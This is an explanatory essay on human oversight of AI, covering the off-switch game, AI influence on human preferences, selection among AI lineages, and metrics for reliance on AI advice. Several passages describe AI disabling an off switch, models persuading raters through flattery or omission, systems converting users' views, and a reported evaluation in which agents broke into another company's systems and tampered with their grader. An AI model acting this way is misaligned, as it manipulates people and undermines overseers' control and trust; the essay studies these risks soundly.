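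An example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows why a robot can do better by asking before it acts. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to a person. Acting without asking is worth 1 on average (half of 10 minus half of 8). If the robot asks first and the person judges perfectly, she will allow the good action and veto the harmful one, so asking is worth 5 on average. A robot whose only aim is to benefit her therefore does better by giving her a veto.

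Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by asking a human who judges perfectly, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, and disappears when it is certain.

### When the person approves too much

The result depends on the human's judgement. In the illustration, asking is worth 5 times the share of good actions she approves, minus 4 times the share of harmful actions she approves. The table shows what happens as her judgement gets worse.

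| How the person responds | Good actions approved | Harmful actions approved | Value of asking | Gain over acting without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 100% | 0% | 5 | 4 |
| Often approves harmful actions | 100% | 80% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Often approves harmful actions and rejects some good ones | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Asking her is worthless once she approves everything. In the last row, asking does harm because she approves good and harmful actions at the same rate, so her answers don't help distinguish them, and she still blocks some good ones.

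Real people can come close to the last row. In the mammogram study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, the inexperienced radiologists accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions and possibly as many of the wrong ones, though the true figure for the wrong ones is probably lower because some radiologists may have chosen a third category that was also wrong. If they accepted 80% of both, asking them would be worth as little as 0.8 in the illustration, while asking the very experienced radiologists would be worth at least 1.9. The stakes are invented, but the comparison suggests that a veto can be valuable or useless depending on which doctor has it.

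Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study imperfect humans, mainly a kind they call "noisily rational". Such a person makes mistakes mostly when little depends on the answer. She approves a harmful action less than half the time, and is as likely to reject a good action as to approve a comparably harmful one. An overreliant person, by contrast, approves harmful actions more often than she rejects good ones, and her errors may be just as common when the stakes are high.

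One of their theorems is general enough to cover her as well. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from asking is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where E[π′] is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. If she approves everything, both terms are zero and the robot gains nothing. If she approves 80% of actions regardless of their value, the first term is zero and the second is negative, so asking does harm. These results match the last two rows of the table, even though the illustration has only two possible values and no bell curve.

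The formula also implies that a designer can't compensate for careless users by making the robot less sure of itself. More uncertainty normally gives the robot more reason to ask, but if the user's approval doesn't depend on the action's value, σ² is multiplied by zero and raising it has no effect. The researchers also find that excessive uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a model where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the switch, but the result doesn't show that uncertainty is enough to prevent this.

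A robot that models a person as an unreliable judge has good reason not to ask for their approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. An adult who approves everything is less disruptive than the toddler but no more useful as a check, so if asking takes any time, the robot does better to stop asking.

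It may be worse if the machine does not know that the person approves everything. Suppose it assumes that people approve every good action and only 5% of harmful ones. Starting from even odds, it will conclude after each approval that the action was about 95% likely to be good, when the real chance is still 50%. It will keep asking and become more confident, even though the answers contain no information. An overconfident machine is also harder to correct, since it has less reason to defer the next time.

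Overreliance therefore removes the information this route to alignment depends on. How much that matters depends on what else the machine can learn from. In the off-switch game, the veto is the only source of information about human preferences, which the researchers call an important limitation. Complaints, written instructions or the eventual results of an action could also reveal mistakes the user approved. But these other sources weaken the machine's reason to respect the veto, because it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know another way, and then decide for itself.

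### Whether serving people's wishes can change them

The assistance game defines human preferences, θ, as "static", and the robot's task is to learn them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that treating preferences as fixed is a mistake. What people intend depends on their surroundings, which increasingly include AI, so a system can satisfy an intention partly by changing it. Their concern applies even to a truthful system that does what people intend and doesn't seek power.

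In the paper, agency roughly means having many worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them. The paper gives several reasons to expect that a system pursuing human approval will reduce agency. Its actions may become too complex for people to evaluate, so people will unknowingly approve some that narrow their options. Simple, predictable goals are also easier to satisfy than complicated ones, which gives a system rewarded for satisfying people a reason to simplify their goals. People may not notice the loss, because they can feel in control without being in control. The paper cites research suggesting that subliminal cues can give people a false sense of having caused something.

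Their remedy is to score each action on how well it fits what the person intends and how it changes the future agency of everyone it affects. The agency score adds up the value of the goals still open to each person. If an action makes a goal less attainable, they multiply that goal's value by a penalty factor. They want to prevent a large gain in one part of life from offsetting the complete loss of another.

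As written, the formula penalises partial losses but not the complete loss of a goal. Suppose a person has two goals worth 10 each, and an action raises the first to 25 and eliminates the second. The penalty factor multiplies the second goal's value, which is now zero, so the total rises from 20 to 25 and the action looks like an improvement. Basing the penalty on the size of the loss would fix this without abandoning the proposal.

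Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations of a person choosing repeatedly among four options with equal long-run value. The options paid 1, 4, 10 and 100, with chances of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% respectively. In the first simulation, an AI only watched 10,000 random choices and estimated which option was best. It rated the third option best 31% of the time and the fourth 18%, because payoffs that vary more produce more volatile estimates.

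Next, the researchers used four similar options and let the person's valuation of each drift at random, with no AI involved. The person kept choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it judged the person to value most, and each recommendation slightly raised the person's valuation of that option. This effect was 1/200 the size of the random influence, but over time the person came to choose only one option.

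Such a small nudge could matter partly because repeated nudges add up. A random walk of 10,000 steps typically ends about 100 steps from where it began, because most of the steps cancel out, but 10,000 nudges of 1/200 of a step in the same direction total 50 steps. Each of the AI's recommendations also made the same recommendation more likely next time. Preventing the AI from updating its picture of the person's values reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved the choices better.

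The simulation shows that a small, consistent influence can outweigh large random ones. It is not evidence that real assistants push in a consistent direction, or that recommending something makes people value it more, because the researchers built both into the model. The simulated person also collected more reward with the AI than without it, and was better off by her own final standards. Anyone who thinks she lost something must therefore believe that having other options matters apart from how much she enjoys the one she has.

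### Whether people's preferences already cover it

Russell's reply to the worry about enfeeblement is that people's preferences already include staying capable. The same reply would apply to agency, because he uses "preferences" to cover everything a person cares about, arbitrarily far into the future, and most people care about having other options.

Mitelut and colleagues expected this reply. They insist that agency must be a separate and primary goal, partly because most safety research relies on human approval and does not represent agency. But in a footnote they accept that ordinary alignment could be enough if it gave AI systems the task of preserving people's long-term agency. With that condition, much of the disagreement is about whether to list agency separately, since a sufficiently complete account of preferences could also include it.

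Disagreement remains about people who don't want to keep an ability. An AI that followed a complete account of their preferences would let them lose it, while an AI with a separate term for human abilities in its objective would protect it against their wishes. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to do more of the evaluating, because people are bad at predicting long-term effects on their own agency. This is in tension with human compatibility, since a machine that decided which of its users' abilities to preserve would have taken over one of the more important judgements they could make.

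The reply holds best when a person knows what she wants to be able to do and the system can find out. Someone who tells a language tutor that she wants to speak Spanish without help has given it a reason to withhold some translations, even when she asks for them. It also helps if the system considers a period long enough for the loss of an ability to matter.

Value alignment fails to ensure human compatibility when a system learns people's preferences from their short-term approval. A language student who uses an AI tutor for translations is likely to rate each one well because it is useful. Her ratings don't record the harm that appears months later, when she has to hold a conversation without the tutor. People sometimes approve of conversations that weaken their own judgement. In principle, the system should treat the student's ratings as imperfect evidence of what she wants, just as it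 should not conclude that a chess player who loses wanted to lose, but it would need other evidence to correct the ratings.

The reply also can't settle which of a person's preferences count when they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) presents a formal model of a person whose preferences an AI can alter. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them has a positive total from the third exposure onwards, and its best strategy is to convert him.

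Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is even worse, because converting him then brings a reward after a single step. The researchers think the standard method of training language models resembles this. People compare finished answers, so a model can earn a better rating by persuading them, for instance by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information. A rater who relies too heavily on the model's tone would reward such persuasion.

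Judging everything by the person's initial preferences creates different problems. If a patient endorsed his own unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot that had learned his preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers also describe a man who has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

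Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help. A system that plans only one step ahead has no time for elaborate manipulation, but it may choose clickbait, which people like at first and later learn to distrust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. One that they propose lets the system influence someone only if every possible resulting version of that person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the system had done nothing. This objective avoids conversions like Bob's, but in several of their examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

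This objective suits questions about lost ability. A student who still wants to write might disagree with her later self, who has stopped caring, about whether an AI should do her essays. The rule would favor neither view and would leave things as they would have been without the AI. It would also block much harmless help, since some possible version of a person can object to almost anything. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people help their friends in acceptable ways without having solved the problem of changing selves.

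Russell doubts that people would accept a machine that understood their long-term wish to stay capable and sometimes refused to help for that reason. Exertion is tiring, so people may design systems that are "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be", and each small step makes the next one easier. Better alignment research would not then preserve people's abilities, because the systems' designers would have chosen not to use it. Researchers have also explored training AI directly to increase people's options. This would not depend on inferring the wish to stay capable from people's behaviour, but people would still be tempted to make the systems more helpful.

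### Alignment that depends on continued correction

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, widespread contact with AI might gradually make people more willing to accept machines acting on their own. He thinks alignment can be tested only against a target fixed in advance, because otherwise almost any bad result can be called misalignment afterwards. But a fixed target goes out of date as values change, and a target updated to match them may be following changes that the AI caused.

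Any measure of alignment based on what users think can rise because the AI has changed the users' values. If 60% of users endorse a chatbot's advice this year and 80% endorse it next year, the advice may have improved or the users may have come to think more like the chatbot. Researchers could separate these explanations by having people who never used the chatbot judge the advice from both years. Books, schools and friends change people's values too, so a change isn't bad merely because it came from a machine. Großmann's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't estimate how much AI has shifted anyone's values. His title is stronger than his position, which allows that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

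The other paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), is about whether people will keep correcting AI. It models competing "lineages", or families of AI systems that share the same underlying model and infrastructure. An aligned copy uses some of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed copy uses all of them to replicate itself. Serving people brings no competitive advantage in itself, because self-directed lineages also benefit when people prosper and can support more AI.

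Copies of an AI system that share a model can all fail together and then need people to restore them. If people preferentially restore the systems that have served them, some alignment acts as insurance, and natural selection can favour it. But if people don't direct their help accurately enough towards aligned systems, selection favours systems with no alignment at all, even among those that can't restore themselves. The same happens if AI gets good enough at restoring itself, even when people target their help perfectly.

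People can also stop targeting their help at the systems that deserve it. Working out which systems those are takes effort, and everyone shares the benefits, so each person does better by leaving the work to others. Lo and Zhao find that targeting can survive if it also brings a private benefit, but only if enough people already do it. As fewer people do it, systems become less aligned, which gives the rest less reason to continue.

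The model doesn't include overreliance, but overreliance would make the targeting less accurate, because a person who accepts whatever an AI produces can't tell which systems have served her well. The model also suggests why it might be hard to keep users careful. Someone who checks an AI's work thoroughly spends her own time on it, while much of the benefit goes to other people through better systems.

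Stricter control by developers or governments is only a partial substitute. In the model, penalties must be strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour, but if they are too strong and the evaluation is imperfect, selection favours systems that look aligned or evade control. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Control can establish alignment, but the alignment erodes after the restrictions end unless people's own responses continue to favour it.

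These results follow from a stylised model, and nobody knows how accurate real people would need to be or how close they are to the minimum. The model is about which systems survive, whereas the off-switch game is about what a single machine has reason to do. Alignment depends on people's judgement in both, which makes the conclusion less sensitive to the details of either. However, a few companies decide which models to train, repair and withdraw, so the accuracy Lo and Zhao describe may depend more on those companies' evaluators than on ordinary users. Overreliance among the evaluators would then be the greater danger, although users still influence the companies through their purchases and complaints.

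## Measuring reliance on a single piece of advice

In the off-switch game, a person's veto is valuable only if she approves good actions more often than harmful ones. Researchers can estimate similar approval rates for real people by giving them questions with known answers, adding advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and recording how they respond. These rates are easy to calculate, but how researchers judge a person's reliance depends heavily on which cases they count and what they compare her with.

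### Answer, advice, answer again

Most experiments adapt the judge-and-advisor set-up from psychology. A participant answers a question without help, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes her own. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can tell whether her first answer, the AI's answer and her final answer were right.

To tell reliance from agreement, researchers need the answer a person gave before seeing the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) add in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the difference matters ethically, because an AI misleads only the people who would have been right without it.

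Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions do not follow this procedure, because people see the advice along with the case instead of answering unaided first. People may also stick with an answer once they have given it. An experiment that asks for a first answer could therefore find less reliance than the same AI would produce in everyday work.

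Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions in this way. She gets 60 right on her own, and the AI gets 75 right.

| Who is right before the advice | Cases | What she does after the advice | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps the shared answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 25 | Adopts the AI's answer in 20 | 20 |
| Only the participant | 10 | Keeps her own answer in 4 | 4 |
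| Neither | 15 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 74 |

When she and the AI are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so they disagree in only 35 cases. The example assumes that she never changes an answer the AI shares. She finishes with 74 correct answers, 14 more than she managed alone but one fewer than if she had always copied the AI. If she had chosen correctly in every disagreement, she would have got 85, because both are wrong in the other 15 cases.

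### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 91%, but it would have been 65% if she had ignored the AI, because she had already given the same answer in 65 cases before seeing the advice. A high agreement rate may reflect easy questions rather than reliance on the AI.

The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. She does this in 26 of 35 cases, or 74%. The measure leaves out cases where she and the AI already agreed, but it doesn't distinguish switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones. With the same 26 switches, she would finish with 84 correct answers if she switched in all 25 cases where the AI was right and one where it was wrong, but with 66 if she switched in all ten cases where it was wrong and 16 where it was right.

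When the answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), researchers most often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it completely, and 0.5 if she moves halfway to it. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of someone who first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155, for a weight of (155 − 150)/(163 − 150) = 5/13, or about 0.38. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down. According to Himmelstein and Budescu, the average weight is usually 0.2 to 0.3, so people tend to give their own estimates much more weight than the advice.

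The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. If three people in ten adopt the advice fully and the rest ignore it, the average is 0.3, just as it would be if everyone moved 30% of the way towards it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses.

The formula also works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If someone estimates 150, hears 151 and changes to 153, the weight is 3, and if the advice is exactly 150, the formula divides by zero. A weight of zero doesn't prove that the advice had no effect, according to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. For example, a person who estimated 150 and heard 151 might keep her estimate but feel more confident in it.

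On a yes-or-no question, the weight of advice can only be 0 or 1, and its average across the disagreements is the switch fraction. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good. A person who moves halfway towards a terrible estimate gets the same 0.5 as one who moves halfway towards an excellent one.

### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer and colleagues account for the quality of the advice with two measures, both limited to cases where the person and the AI disagree.

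- Relative AI reliance is how often the person adopts the AI's correct answer after a wrong first answer. In the example it is 20/25, or 0.8.
- Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps a correct first answer when the AI's answer is wrong. In the example it is 4/10, or 0.4.

Under this approach, she underrelied in the five cases where she rejected correct advice in favor of her own wrong answer, and overrelied in the six where she gave up her own correct answer to follow wrong advice.

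The two measures are most useful together. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. Someone who decides by tossing a coin scores about 0.5 on both. The two scores add up to 1 for anyone who is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong. The participant's scores add up to 1.2, which suggests that she has a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

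This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed the answers of 199. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted.

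Without the highlighting, participants gave up a wrong answer for correct advice in 29.6% of the cases where they could have (relative AI reliance), and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 71.9% (relative self-reliance). The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in the other 28.1% of cases, almost the same rate at which they switched to correct advice, so their self-reliance mostly shows that they were reluctant to change their minds.

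With the highlighting, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same at 69.5%. These participants switched in about 39% of the cases where they should have and 31% of those where they should not have, a modest sign that they could tell the two kinds of case apart. People in both groups had little knowledge to draw on, since they were right only about 55% of the time before the advice.

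Schemmer and colleagues' two measures don't show how often each kind of disagreement occurs. In the 100-case example, the AI alone is right 25 times and the participant alone is right ten times, so a given increase in relative AI reliance adds two and a half times as many correct answers as the same increase in relative self-reliance. Raising her relative AI reliance from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowering her relative self-reliance from 0.4 to 0.3 would leave their sum at 1.2 but increase her expected number of correct answers from 74 to 75.5.

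Both measures also leave out the 65 cases where she and the AI agreed from the start, since, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, such cases can't reveal reliance. But the AI's advice could still be harmful in the 15 where both are wrong, because a person who doubted her answer might have checked it if the AI had not confirmed it. Raees and Papangelis describe another approach, from Cabitza and colleagues, that classifies such cases as "detrimental reliance".

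### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A person can lose points by following the AI too often or too seldom, or by following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these problems by comparing real people with an ideal chooser, who sees the question and both answers and picks the one more likely to be right.

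| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level, γ | Probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differed from the first answer | 26/35, or 74% |
| Rational baseline, R∅ | The better of two scores, the person's alone and the AI's alone | 75 |
| Rational benchmark, R | The ideal chooser's expected score | 85 |
| Room for improvement, Δ | R − R∅ | 10 |
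| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ | The ideal chooser's expected score if forced to have the person's reliance level | 84 |
| Actual performance, B | The person's score with the AI | 74 |
| Reliance loss | (R − Rᵐ) / Δ | 1/10, or 0.1 |
| Discrimination loss | (Rᵐ − B) / Δ | 10/10, or 1 |

The ideal chooser follows the AI in exactly the 25 disagreements where it is right, so the appropriate reliance level is 25/35, or 71%. The participant followed it 26 times. An ideal chooser forced to do the same would accept all 25 correct answers and one wrong one, and would finish with 84, one point lower than at the appropriate reliance level.

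The participant scored ten points less than that because she followed the AI in the wrong cases. She accepted six wrong answers instead of one, and rejected five correct answers that she should have accepted. Her two losses add up to 1.1 times the room for improvement because she finished below the rational baseline. She and the AI did not achieve complementarity, which means doing better together than either does alone.

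The division matters for deciding how to help her. Although she accepted six of the AI's errors, a general warning to trust it less would probably lower her score. If she reversed one of her 26 switches at random, she would have a 20 in 26 chance of losing a correct answer and only a 6 in 26 chance of recovering one. She needs help telling which questions the AI gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues measure reliance loss in points rather than by distance from the ideal reliance level, because the distance can be misleading. If the person and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would score about equally badly, so someone could follow the AI far more often than the ideal chooser does and lose little or nothing.

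### How much the ideal chooser knows

The benchmark of 85 is an upper bound because it assumes the ideal chooser can always tell whether the AI or the participant is right. No real person could know this from the questions alone.

Suppose instead that nothing about a question indicated whether the participant or the AI was right. The ideal chooser would know only that the AI is right in 25 of the 35 disagreements, so the best policy would be to always follow it. The benchmark would fall to 75, the same as the baseline, and the appropriate reliance level would rise to 100%. At 74%, the participant would be relying on the AI far too little, although by the upper-bound benchmark she relies on it slightly too much.

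The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. If she had chosen her 26 switches at random, she could have expected about 71 correct answers. She got 74, so she may have had some idea of when the AI was right, although the three extra correct answers could easily be luck. The best score anyone could have achieved with the available clues is harder to estimate.

Guo and colleagues face this problem whenever each question is a unique text. Data from a single copy of a question can't show how often the AI would be right on similar questions, so an ideal chooser who learns from those data appears to know every answer. Their main analyses use this chooser's performance as an upper bound. They also calculate a lower bound by grouping questions with similar features and letting the ideal chooser learn only how well people and the AI do within each group. They limit the number of groups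 by checking the results on data they had set aside. Their main conclusions about three published experiments held with either bound.

### Three experiments reanalysed

In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with varying amounts of help from an AI. In the original analysis, participants did better as the AI gave them more information, and best when it showed both its verdict and its accuracy. In the reanalysis, always following the AI gave better results than participants achieved with any kind of AI advice. Even the ideal chooser gained little from also having the human answers. The AI was so much better than people at the task that the experiment could hardly have revealed complementarity.

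Displaying the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting parts of the review did, with similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI was better than they were. Their data don't test this explanation directly, and it is puzzling because a single overall percentage doesn't show which reviews the AI got wrong.

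The law-test study matters most because the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people 20 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was 65% accurate, close to the 67% that unaided people scored in a pilot. About 100 people took part in each version of the experiment. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence beside the question, and some also saw arguments for one or two of the answers, which a researcher had condensed or written.

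People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored about 20% higher, in relative terms, than unaided people, and they also outscored the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their scores. Explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

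Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than was ideal in every version. But an ideal chooser who followed it just as often would have scored almost as well as one who could follow it at any rate. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). People with the AI's advice did better than both the AI alone and people without the advice, but they gained only a small part of what was possible. They suggest that explanations should help people recognise which questions the AI is likely to get wrong, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

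I would not infer too much about

 the exact size of these losses. The AI was wrong on only seven of the 20 questions, so any finding about how people respond to its errors rests on those seven. Participants also saw the advice along with each question, so nobody recorded their first answers. The reanalysis fills the gap by treating the unaided answer to each question as a random draw from the answers people give to it. Someone who would have chosen the AI's answer anyway can therefore count as having followed it, which may exaggerate the reliance level.

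The test's format may also have kept the reliance loss small. On a question with four options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and following the AI then doesn't lower accuracy. An ideal chooser forced to follow the AI too often could do the extra following on such questions. This doesn't undermine the finding about discrimination loss, but a yes-or-no test might have shown a larger reliance loss.

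Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) ran the third experiment, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others made their own prediction first and then revised it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, the people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to following the AI at the right rate, but it didn't help them choose when to follow it. This supports the worry that the standard procedure changes the behaviour it measures.

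### Why an accepted error may not be overreliance

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of overreliance, accepting a wrong answer from an AI, leads to contradictions. The 100-case participant did better with the AI than alone, but she would have scored one point higher by following it every time, which suggests that she relied on it too little. Yet she gave up six correct answers for the AI's wrong ones, which the usual definition counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues found the same conflict in published studies, where people did worse than the AI alone and most of their lost points came from accepting its errors.

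The definition also doesn't distinguish between two mistakes that can lead a person to accept a wrong answer. She may misjudge how accurate the AI is, in which case telling her its success rate could help. Or she may know the success rate but fail to work out whether to follow this particular answer, perhaps because she has little reason to make the effort.

The usual definition also treats all accepted errors as equally serious. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of being right on one question and the AI has a 45% chance. On another question, her chance is 90% and the AI's is 20%. If she follows the AI on both and it is wrong both times, the two failures count the same, even though following it was nearly reasonable on the first question and a very poor decision on the second.

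These arguments are convincing about what overreliance means, but they are harder to apply. On the upper-bound benchmark, the ideal chooser never accepts a wrong answer from the AI when the person's own was right, so every such acceptance counts as a loss, just as it does under the definition that Guo and colleagues reject. Their framework still separates following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases, which the usual definition does not. But it measures decisions against what people could have known only to the extent that the lower bound captures the clues available to them.

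Counting accepted errors is also useful for other purposes. A hospital wants to know how many wrong suggestions its doctors accept, whether or not each decision was reasonable. Similarly, a supervisor whose job is to catch errors has failed to catch one when they accept a wrong suggestion. But the count does not prove that a person relied on the system more than its quality justified.

### Reliance and decision quality

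Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish how much people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Their approach works without recording people's answers before they see the advice, so it suits workplaces where the advice appears immediately. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a person accepts seven of its answers. If she accepts all the correct ones, she scores 100%. If she rejects three correct answers and accepts all the wrong ones, she scores 40%. She could also score 60% or 80% with the same amount of reliance.

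Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance with a number called Q. It is 0 if the person's accuracy is the lowest possible for the share of the AI's answers she accepts, and 1 if it is the highest possible. The 100-case participant finished with the AI's answer 91 times, so she had to get between 66 and 84 cases right. She got 74 right, which gives a Q of (74 − 66)/(84 − 66), or 0.44.

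They also use an invented example to show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a change to a system has helped. An AI is 70% accurate, and people accept half of its answers without being able to tell good ones from bad, so they are right 50% of the time. One kind of explanation lowers acceptance to 30%, and people accept only correct answers. Another raises acceptance to 90%, and people reject only correct answers. People's accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but the first explanation makes them much better at choosing which answers to accept, while the second makes them worse at it and leads them to follow the AI more.

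By the same mathematics, a very accurate AI leaves a person little room to improve on its answers. To do better than an AI that is right 70% of the time, she has to accept more than 40% of its answers. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to accept more than 90% and be right about most of the few she rejects. So as systems improve, an experiment that finds no complementarity becomes weaker evidence that people are using them badly.

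### What researchers now use

Researchers have not agreed on a measure. In their April 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight reported agreement rates and eight reported switch fractions, usually together. The review's list of measures does not include Guo and colleagues' two losses. In at least some of their experiments, 20 of the studies asked participants to answer before showing them the advice.

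Even studies that report "overreliance" may not be measuring the same thing. The table applies five definitions to the 100-case participant.

| Definition of overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's wrong answers that she ends up giving | 21/25 | 84% |
| Share of her correct first answers that she gives up when the AI is wrong | 6/10 | 60% |
| Correct first answers that she gives up, as a share of all disagreements | 6/35 | 17% |
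| Reliance level above the ideal chooser's (upper bound) | 74% against 71% | 3 percentage points too high |
| Share of the AI's answers accepted, above the AI's accuracy | 91% against 75% | 16 percentage points too high |

The 84% is so high because it includes the 15 questions she would have got wrong anyway. The same questions help explain the gap between the last two rows. Schoeffer and colleagues compare her with someone who rejects all 25 of the AI's errors, while Guo and colleagues' ideal chooser can avoid only the ten on questions she had answered correctly herself. All five calculations are correct, but comparing 84% from one study with 17% from another would be badly misleading.

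Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the counts in the first table, which show how often both, one or neither were right and what people did in each case. Readers could then calculate whichever measure they prefer. Researchers should also report how accurate the person and the AI were on their own, since a relative self-reliance of 0.4 means something different for an expert than for someone who is nearly guessing.

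Raees and Papangelis also found that most measures cover one-off decisions with a fixed correct answer, which an open conversation may not have. They found that few studies track how people's reliance changes as they use a system.

Relative self-reliance is also harder to measure when the AI is more accurate, because researchers can calculate it only from cases where the AI is wrong and the person was right. If an AI is right 99 times in 100, a study with 100 ordinary questions will provide about one such case at most. Researchers can use far more questions or, as Schemmer and colleagues did, choose ones that the AI gets wrong. Choosing them provides enough errors to study, but it gives participants a less reliable AI than people would actually use, as in the mammogram experiment.

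## Checking whether people still catch the AI's errors

When an AI is usually right, a person can score well by agreeing with it, so their average accuracy is a poor measure of whether they would notice a mistake. For example, if an AI gets 90 of 100 questions right, a reviewer who approves every answer scores 90. A reviewer who corrects five of the ten errors but also changes five correct answers to wrong ones scores 90 too, but only this second reviewer would be likely to catch errors if the AI got worse.

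To tell these reviewers apart, researchers have to separate the questions the AI got wrong from those it got right. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person ends up right. The false override rate is the share of the AI's right answers on which the person ends up wrong. The first reviewer scores 0% on both. The second has a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 5.6%.

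A catch rate covers all the AI's errors, while relative self-reliance covers only the errors on questions the person had first answered correctly. The participant in the 100-case example had a relative self-reliance of 40%, but she ended up right on only four of the AI's 25 errors, a catch rate of 16%. She also ended up wrong on five questions the AI had answered correctly. When the AI is more accurate than the person reviewing it, the two achieve complementarity only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce.

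### People and AI make different mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured these rates in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Many of the questions resemble AI oversight tasks, such as judging whether an AI's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. At least three people answered each question in each version of the study, and the most common answer counted as the committee's.

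Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but they often got different questions wrong. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, or 76.6% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet.

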